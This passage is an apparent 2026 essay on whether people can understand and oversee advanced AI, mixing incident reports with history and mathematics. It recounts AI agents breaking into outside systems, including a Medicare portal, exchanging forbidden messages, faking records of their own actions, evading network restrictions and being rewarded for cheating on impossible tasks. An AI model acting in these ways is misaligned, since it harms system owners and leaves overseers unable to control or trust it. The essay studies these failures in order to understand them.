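Which explanation is correct matters for prevention. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have made the attack less likely by not storing them anywhere the agents might look. That would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were worried about the marking. An observer who saw only the break-in would very likely have concluded, as OpenAI did at first, that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

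OpenAI also reported in August that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which is good evidence that hopeless tasks drove much of what happened. OpenAI then reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that forbidden messages between agents, and attempts to probe the system around them, had become more common as the run went on. It thinks that training rewarded some of this behaviour and so may have encouraged it.

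This explanation is useful because OpenAI can remove impossible tasks and change the rewards. But it explains the behaviour by the agents' circumstances and history, and leaves open what in the weights produced it and whether further training would change it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour in such incidents, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause.

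The evidence is also open to doubt. METR relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to infer their motives, and these can leave out what actually drove a decision. Some agents had also experimented with faking the record of their own actions, and METR found such fakes in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Those fakes were small and easy to spot, but METR may have missed others that were better hidden.

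The researchers could not read 1,300 very long records in the time they had, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One, for example, failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

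METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. Hugging Face also used AI to save time, going through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so it ran a model with published weights on its own machines.

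### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the records of its earlier training and tests. In August it discovered that on 18 June an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. The agent had retrieved both public and non-public files. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI says the agent did not reach any personal health records.

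OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody at the responsible agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, according to documents the government later gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI had taken nearly eight weeks to learn what its agent had done, and the people who ran the portal did not find out for about another month.

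Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to inform people because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Medicare case supports his view, because the agency could close the portal without knowing why an AI agent had sought the files. People often need to know what a system has done long before they need to know why, and a company that doesn't tell them what happened until it can explain why leaves them unable to protect themselves.

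Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI, the only party in a position to find the breach, had the evidence in its own files all along. It is now using its models to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and has informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Like the mountain of tape in Weinberg's example, these records are of little use until someone knows what to look for.

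Better monitoring would shorten such delays only if someone acted on the alerts. On 20 September, in one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause much of its work on its most capable models, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which relays the company's report, the monitoring system detected the contact after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began to look at it three minutes later, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI also found that it had misread some earlier alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was after, OpenAI had taken this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, though its requests had in fact gone out.

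### Code that nobody wrote

Programmers can also lose track of how their code works if nobody reads it, even though code is not a black box like a model's weights and a trained person can read it.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. This self-reported figure doesn't show how closely people directed the work. An engineer may have specified a change in detail and read every line of the result, or done neither.

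In most software companies, a second programmer reviews a change before it is added to the codebase. When people wrote the code, the programmer who made a change understood it at the time, and so did a careful reviewer. When a model writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who ever understands it.

Reviewers also have more to read. He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers whose output doubled. Suppose a team produces 40 changes a week and spends 20 hours reviewing them, or half an hour each. If the team starts to produce 80 changes and the review hours stay the same, each change gets 15 minutes. The team could spend more time on review, which would use up part of the gain, or have another model do some of the reviewing, in which case even fewer people would know what the code does.

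Companies can watch for damage by counting reverts, which are changes that someone later undoes. A rise in reverts is a bad sign, but a steady rate doesn't rule out damage. People revert a change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change, and both become harder when nobody knows the code well.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether developers understand what they build with AI. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.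 Those who asked it to explain things did much better than those who let it do the work, which suggests that how people use it matters a good deal, but the groups were too small to be sure. The study also measured what people remembered shortly after first using a library, and an experienced engineer who reviews code in a familiar system may do better.

Programmers have always worked on code they didn't write, which is a reasonable objection to these worries. Engineers leave, and their successors inherit software with missing or misleading documentation. AI-written code is in some ways easier to understand, since a model can explain it at any time. The explanation could be wrong, but people can check it by reading the code or running a test, which is harder to do when a model explains its own reasoning. The main change is in the amount of code that nobody understands. A company used to build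 it up over many years, as people left, and now it can do so in a few months with its whole staff still there.

### Older warnings

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes much of this problem in chemical plants, power stations and similar places. Engineers automate a process because they think people do it less well, then ask people to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge saw two difficulties with this. People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and even a highly motivated person can keep it up for only about half an hour. They also lose skills they no longer practise, though they will need them most in an emergency, when the situation is unusual and there is little time.

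She added that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, nobody can check in real time whether those decisions are correct. People can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. METR's researchers were in a similar position when they spot-checked a thousand pages of analysis by agents they could not fully rely on.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a light on the control panel led the operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next before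 anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices might not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

The Hugging Face attack fits only half of Perrow's theory. Agents that were supposed to be alone came into contact through a service for distributing software, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But the events were not tightly coupled, at least on a human timescale. Seven weeks passed between the first note in May and the crash in July, and the attack itself lasted days. OpenAI had time to step in, so treating the accident as inevitable would understate the company's responsibility.

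Writing about machine learning in 2019, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer without knowing why it works. He was comparing it to technical debt, programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now and create work later. A small intellectual debt may be sensible, and aspirin helped patients before doctors knew why it worked. Zittrain worried that many such debts would build up in systems that use each other's results, with no one keeping track of them.

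One of his examples involves no machine learning at all. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were offering the same out-of-print book about flies, and each used a program to set its price. One program set it at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other set it at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Anyone can understand either rule, but each time both programs had run, the prices had risen by a factor of

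0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a book that starts at $40 costs over a million dollars after 43 rounds. A biologist noticed when the cheaper copy had reached $1.7 million, and the price passed $23 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of ordinary software that its own staff had written. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, explained what went wrong in a 2013 order against the firm.

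Knight's system split customers' large orders into small ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was switched on by the setting once used for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

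When the market opened, that server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. It sent more than four million while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The staff could see that something was badly wrong, but not why. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

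Knight's staff also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg. The firm had not set up these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The Knight case fits Perrow's theory better than the OpenAI case does, because old code, a reused setting and one forgotten server combined in a way nobody foresaw, and losses mounted at about $10 million a minute. It also shows that people who don't know why a system is failing may be unable to step in effectively. Knight's staff could act at any time, but what they did made things worse.

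So people can lose track of what they have built even when it contains no neural network, but a fault in a network is harder to find and remove after an accident. Investigators could trace Knight's loss to particular lines of code and one server, and a programmer who deleted Power Peg could be certain that it would never run again. Power Peg also did not work around the staff's attempts to stop it, whereas OpenAI's agents had found a new way to exchange messages within days of losing the old one. OpenAI could repair the software that the agents had exploited because people can read that software. It had no comparable way to find the tendency to cheat in the research model's weights and remove it, so it locked the model away.

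## What happens when AI produces results that people cannot follow?

Investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written, even though nobody could read the weights that produced it. Sometimes the output is hard to follow too. Even a grandmaster may be unable to say why a chess program's move is good, though anyone can play it.

Chess grandmasters trust the top programs because the programs win, even though some of the moves make no sense to them. They study these programs closely and play better for it. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* recounts that the World Computer Chess Championship took place for the last time in October 2024, because people could no longer beat the top programs and the organisers saw no research value in making them stronger. People could still improve on a computer's play in 2005, when two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and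 supercomputers in a tournament. Asimov Press thinks that a human partner has added nothing since 2017, when AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people don't know, people may be able to learn them too. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such knowledge and teach it. AlphaZero's chess knowledge, unlike Deep Blue's, is in its weights, so the researchers first had to extract it.

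The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for a direction in its activations, much like a probe's, that gave the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, or a lower score if the plan works by preventing something. They also wanted the direction to use few activations. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) on the chosen continuation and (1, 1, 2) on a rejected one. Both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) separate the two, but the method selects (1, 0, 0) because it uses one activation instead of three.

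Many of these directions apply to a single position or represent something players already know, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves more often in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games worked better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

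Nobody had words for the remaining concepts, so Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach them to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

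| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 afterwards. The second set may have been easier, since the puzzles varied in difficulty. The researchers had compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but they compared each grandmaster only with their own earlier score. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

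The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero would have placed it elsewhere first, to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained how the pawn's new position would help White attack later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. But another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and then missed AlphaZero's choice in a later puzzle on the same concept. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

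The grandmasters seem to have learned parts of some ideas. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, reports that it is hard to judge how fully they understood them. The experiment also depended on AlphaZero having shown its strength by winning chess games, which let researchers use its moves as the right answers.

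### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can have a computer check a result if someone writes its proof in a language such as Lean. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*). A person accepts this at a glance, but in Lean the author has to define "even" exactly and justify taking out the 2 by a rule that Lean already accepts. The program then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. (Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so a finished proof must not contain one.) The check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, just as an arbiter can check that every move in a chess game was legal without knowing either player's plan.

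Well before modern AI, mathematicians faced a proof too long to check by hand. It was a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and used a computer to show that none of them could occur in such a map. Some mathematicians were uneasy that nobody could check the proof by hand, but in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that was verified with the proof checker Coq.

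The precedent is only partial, because Appel and Haken devised the strategy and could explain it. Nobody could follow the mass of separate cases. With a proof by an AI system, people may not know the strategy either.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), most mathematicians believed the result because the Lean code compiled, but they struggled to learn anything from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

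The paper and the Lean code also differed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple example to explain how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. The Lean proof was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

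In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So a mathematician who spends months on the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

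A proof checker also cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the author declares both as natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated into Lean and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, they found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. People therefore still have to understand the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

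### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function closely connected to the prime numbers.

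About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation so far, and that figure may overstate how much a computer has checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reviewed 38 of the families and at first labelled 19 as having their headline result in Lean. But the labels came from files and descriptions in the repository, and nobody compiled the code to confirm them. In two of the 19, including the Riemann result, the coverage the reviewers inspected was partial. In five more families, Lean covered only a companion result or supporting steps.

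A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction in two papers that depended on it. It revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

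Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he saw were better at citing other people's work. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article in which Melissa Lee describes a colleague, a senior mathematician, who tried to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting and said he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Others were delighted, including Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person would win an instant Fields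 Medal for the Riemann result, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Without a Lean proof, mathematicians can ask other AI models to look for errors, but finding none is weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem more than 55 years old. Leading models found nothing wrong in twelve rounds of checks, but a specialised tool called OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. The same tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's own review had missed all eleven mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the papers' main conclusions survived revision.

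Mathematicians cannot yet check OpenAI's largest recent claim. In late October, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### The route to a proof

Even if every one of these proofs were correct, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, would still think that mathematicians had lost something. Schliesser, discussing an early 2026 interview with Tao, describes a machine that has "helicoptered" to an answer, whereas mathematicians who work their own way there learn which tools work and how different areas connect, even when they run into dead ends.

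Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. But Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken later built on Kempe's ideas to prove the theorem. If a machine had supplied a correct but unreadable proof in 1879, mathematicians would have had the answer nearly a century earlier, but they might have had much less reason to develop those methods.

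How much people need to understand a result depends on what they want from it. A faster algorithm is useful even if nobody understands the proof that it works. The Navier–Stokes result is different, because engineers gain little from learning that the equations can break down under special conditions. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was also working on the problem, told NPR that deeper insight could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. People would have to understand the argument to gain that insight.

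People might still come to understand such results later. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, and *What the Machine Invented* searches the October manuscripts for methods that mathematicians could use elsewhere. If such efforts succeed, some of the loss that Tao describes will be temporary. Better explanations would not remove his other worry. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warned that even a rumour of someone's progress can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem before the original project has matured. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

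### Discoveries that nobody can absorb

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. Newsroom America reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because physics aims to understand everything from first principles. But he suggests that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

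Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero experiment, wants people to learn at least some of what these networks know. But the excerpt from Huckins's book points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A scientist has to explain a method to colleagues, while a grandmaster can win with an idea that is hard to put into words.

Asimov Press uses the term "legibility problem" for the risk that scientific knowledge produced by AI will not fit human understanding. This differs from the opacity of the network, because researchers might trace a model's calculations and still not grasp the resulting theory. Asimov Press worries most that discoveries will go unused because AI will produce more than laboratories, clinics and regulators can examine or apply.

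It also claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. That is too strong, since doctors prescribe metformin without fully understanding how it works. But they rely on it because trials have tested it, and institutions can run only so many trials. Mathematics already has a similar bottleneck. If an expert needed two weeks for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, checking them all would take one person about 28 years. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40 pages of summaries overwhelming.

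### Cheap and expensive checks

The danger of relying on a result that nobody can follow depends greatly on how hard the result is to check by other means.

| Result | Independent check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess move | Play many games from the position | Very little |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Making sure the statement is the intended one |
| Computer program | Run tests | Tests cover only some cases |
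| New drug | Give it to patients in a trial | Time, cost and rare side effects |
| Economic policy | Adopt it and see what happens | No way to rerun history without it |

Much of science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Lean would reject a proof with a missing step, but a psychology paper can read well without a detail that would change how people judge it. Litvak didn't measure how often the systems reported errors that weren't there, which also affects how useful they would be to a human reviewer.

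Biology is harder than chess partly because its experiments are slow. A program can play thousands of games overnight from the same starting position, whereas patients differ from one another and some harms take years to appear. A model might recommend an excellent drug for reasons that no biologist can follow, but researchers would have to test it on cells, animals and then people to find out how good it was, with little idea which side effects to look for. If the model recommended a thousand drugs, an explanation they could follow would also help them decide which to try first.

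Policy advice is even harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a country abolish one tax and raise another. The government can sometimes try the change in a few regions first, but people and businesses may behave differently once it applies everywhere. Even if the economy then grows, many other things will have changed in the same years, so the growth may have another cause. People also disagree about what counts as success, whereas chess players accept the same rule for winning. A minister who cannot follow the reasoning behind the advice therefore has few other ways to judge it. The minister could ask how confident the system is, but Tao complains that current AI tools rate their own confidence inaccurately and tend to present every answer as certain.

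## Is AI advancing faster than people's understanding of it?

A mathematician who can't follow an AI-written proof this year may be able to in ten years, after someone has rewritten it, and the delay does little harm. Delay is much riskier when people don't yet understand a machine that is already in use. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this argument in *Science* in 1960, when learning machines could do little more than play board games.

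### The machine that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may be able to comprehend any machine they can build "sooner or later", but he worried about the delay. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, too late to prevent any damage, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. Wiener concluded that people's understanding has to grow at the same pace as the machine's performance.

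Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM. Programs of this kind judged a move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a weight. The program periodically reviewed its record of earlier games and changed the weights to favour what had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. He thought the makers of such machines therefore no longer had fully effective control over them.

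That doesn't follow, since a programmer who loses every game can still switch the computer off. Wiener's better argument was that people may have every means of stopping a machine and not know that they should. Similarly, a patient with ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

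Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. Newspapers covered both men. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows one headline about evil thinking machines and another in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains are no threat.

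Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from. Everything in a neural network's weights results from code, examples and random numbers that people supplied. But people can supply all of these without knowing what the network will do. The four examples that trained the nine-number network did not determine whether it would answer 0 or 2 to the pair (2, 0). Samuel's category of "subsidiary intentions" is also too broad. Someone could say that the attack on Hugging Face derived from OpenAI's instruction to pass a test, but nobody could have used that description to predict the attack.

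Wiener's argument about timing has held up better, though he mostly blamed the speed of machines. Speed was decisive at Knight Capital but mattered much less in the OpenAI case, where people had weeks of warning.

In draft comments on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession". According to Samuel, Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel conceded that microchips had greatly narrowed that difference, but he thought the reassuring conclusion was still valid, even though he had given up much of the reason for it. He did have other evidence, since computers had by then done a lot of good and few of the things Wiener feared had happened.

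### Falling behind while learning more

*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, attributes to Wiener the view that people become less able to understand machines as the machines become more capable. His article gives some support for this reading, since he writes that automation leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the machine's steps. But his argument about timing requires only that understanding grow more slowly than capability. Researchers know far more about neural networks than they did when AlexNet appeared in 2012, but they could still be falling behind.

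There is some evidence that AI models can become more capable without becoming harder to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no correlation between their benchmark performance and how interpretable people found them. The large general-purpose models were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. But DINOv3, one of the most capable, was also among the most interpretable of the general-purpose group. Six models are too few to rule out a trend, and a person can find a model's features readable without knowing how the model combines them.

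Forty years ago, engineers built expert systems out of readable rules, and these proved inadequate. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) infers that whatever makes language models valuable must be the part that such rules cannot fully capture. If no other kind of explanation could capture it either, every valuable advance would widen the gap between what AI can do and what people understand about it. But an explanation doesn't have to be a list of rules. Nanda and colleagues used angles and cosines to explain how a network does modular addition, and their account predicted the network's output well enough to replace it. Nobody has done this for a capability that people would pay for, so valuable advances could still widen the gap in practice.

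### Amodei's race

The best-known modern version of Wiener's worry is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

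Amodei wanted a tool like a medical scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He said he would bet strongly on having a reliable version for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By his dates, powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before that. Anthropic also set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei added that partial progress would still help, because each advance in interpretability makes a model's problems somewhat easier to diagnose.

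In late 2026, the forecast looks closer to being met than the goal does. An unreleased OpenAI model has produced claimed proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and agents have acted on their own across other companies' networks for days. These systems are not yet a country of geniuses, and it is hard to tell how far the mathematical ability extends to subjects such as medicine or economics. But Amodei was concerned about highly autonomous systems, and the Hugging Face attack showed a fair amount of autonomy.

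Progress towards the 2027 goal is harder to see. The Jacobian lens has helped Anthropic's auditors, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from a few selected cases. In a November survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. Anthropic has until the end of 2027, but people may still disagree then about whether it succeeded, because nobody can say that a tool detects *most* problems without knowing roughly how many there are.

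In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, the journal that had published Wiener's article, Horvitz and West raised three worries: AI that designs AI, agents that talk to agents, and AI that understands people better than they understand it. All three already have examples. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board, and the models that Gema and colleagues tested tailored answers to political views they had inferred from users' emails. Better interpretability tools might help with the first two problems, but they would do little for a user mid-conversation, who has no access to the tools and no reason to suspect anything.

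### How fast capability grows

Comparing how fast AI capability and people's understanding of it are advancing requires a measure of each. The best-known measure for capability is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore fail at about half of two-hour tasks, so people can't trust it with jobs of that length.

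METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

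These differences in doubling time lead to large differences in yearly growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year. One that doubles every four months grows 8-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

The newest values can't show which rate is right. METR (May 2026) says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16. The collection has few tasks that long, so a model that passes nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Nobody can therefore tell from this measure whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, but this matters less. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks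 of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

A horizon also summarizes one kind of work. According to an article from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, people have barely any scientific understanding of what current systems can do or where they fail. The gap in understanding therefore includes the systems' behaviour as well as the inner workings that produce it.

### No unit for understanding

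Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. It's a useful phrase, but nobody can subtract one from the other, because only capability has anything like a unit. The survey proposes a common framework for judging interpretability claims, and there would be little need for one if researchers already agreed on a measure. The existing candidates all leave out something important:

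| Candidate | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with one main job | About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | How the neurons combine |
| Prompts for which a graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter, for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Most of the mechanism, even in the successes |
| Features found | 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet | How many there are in total |
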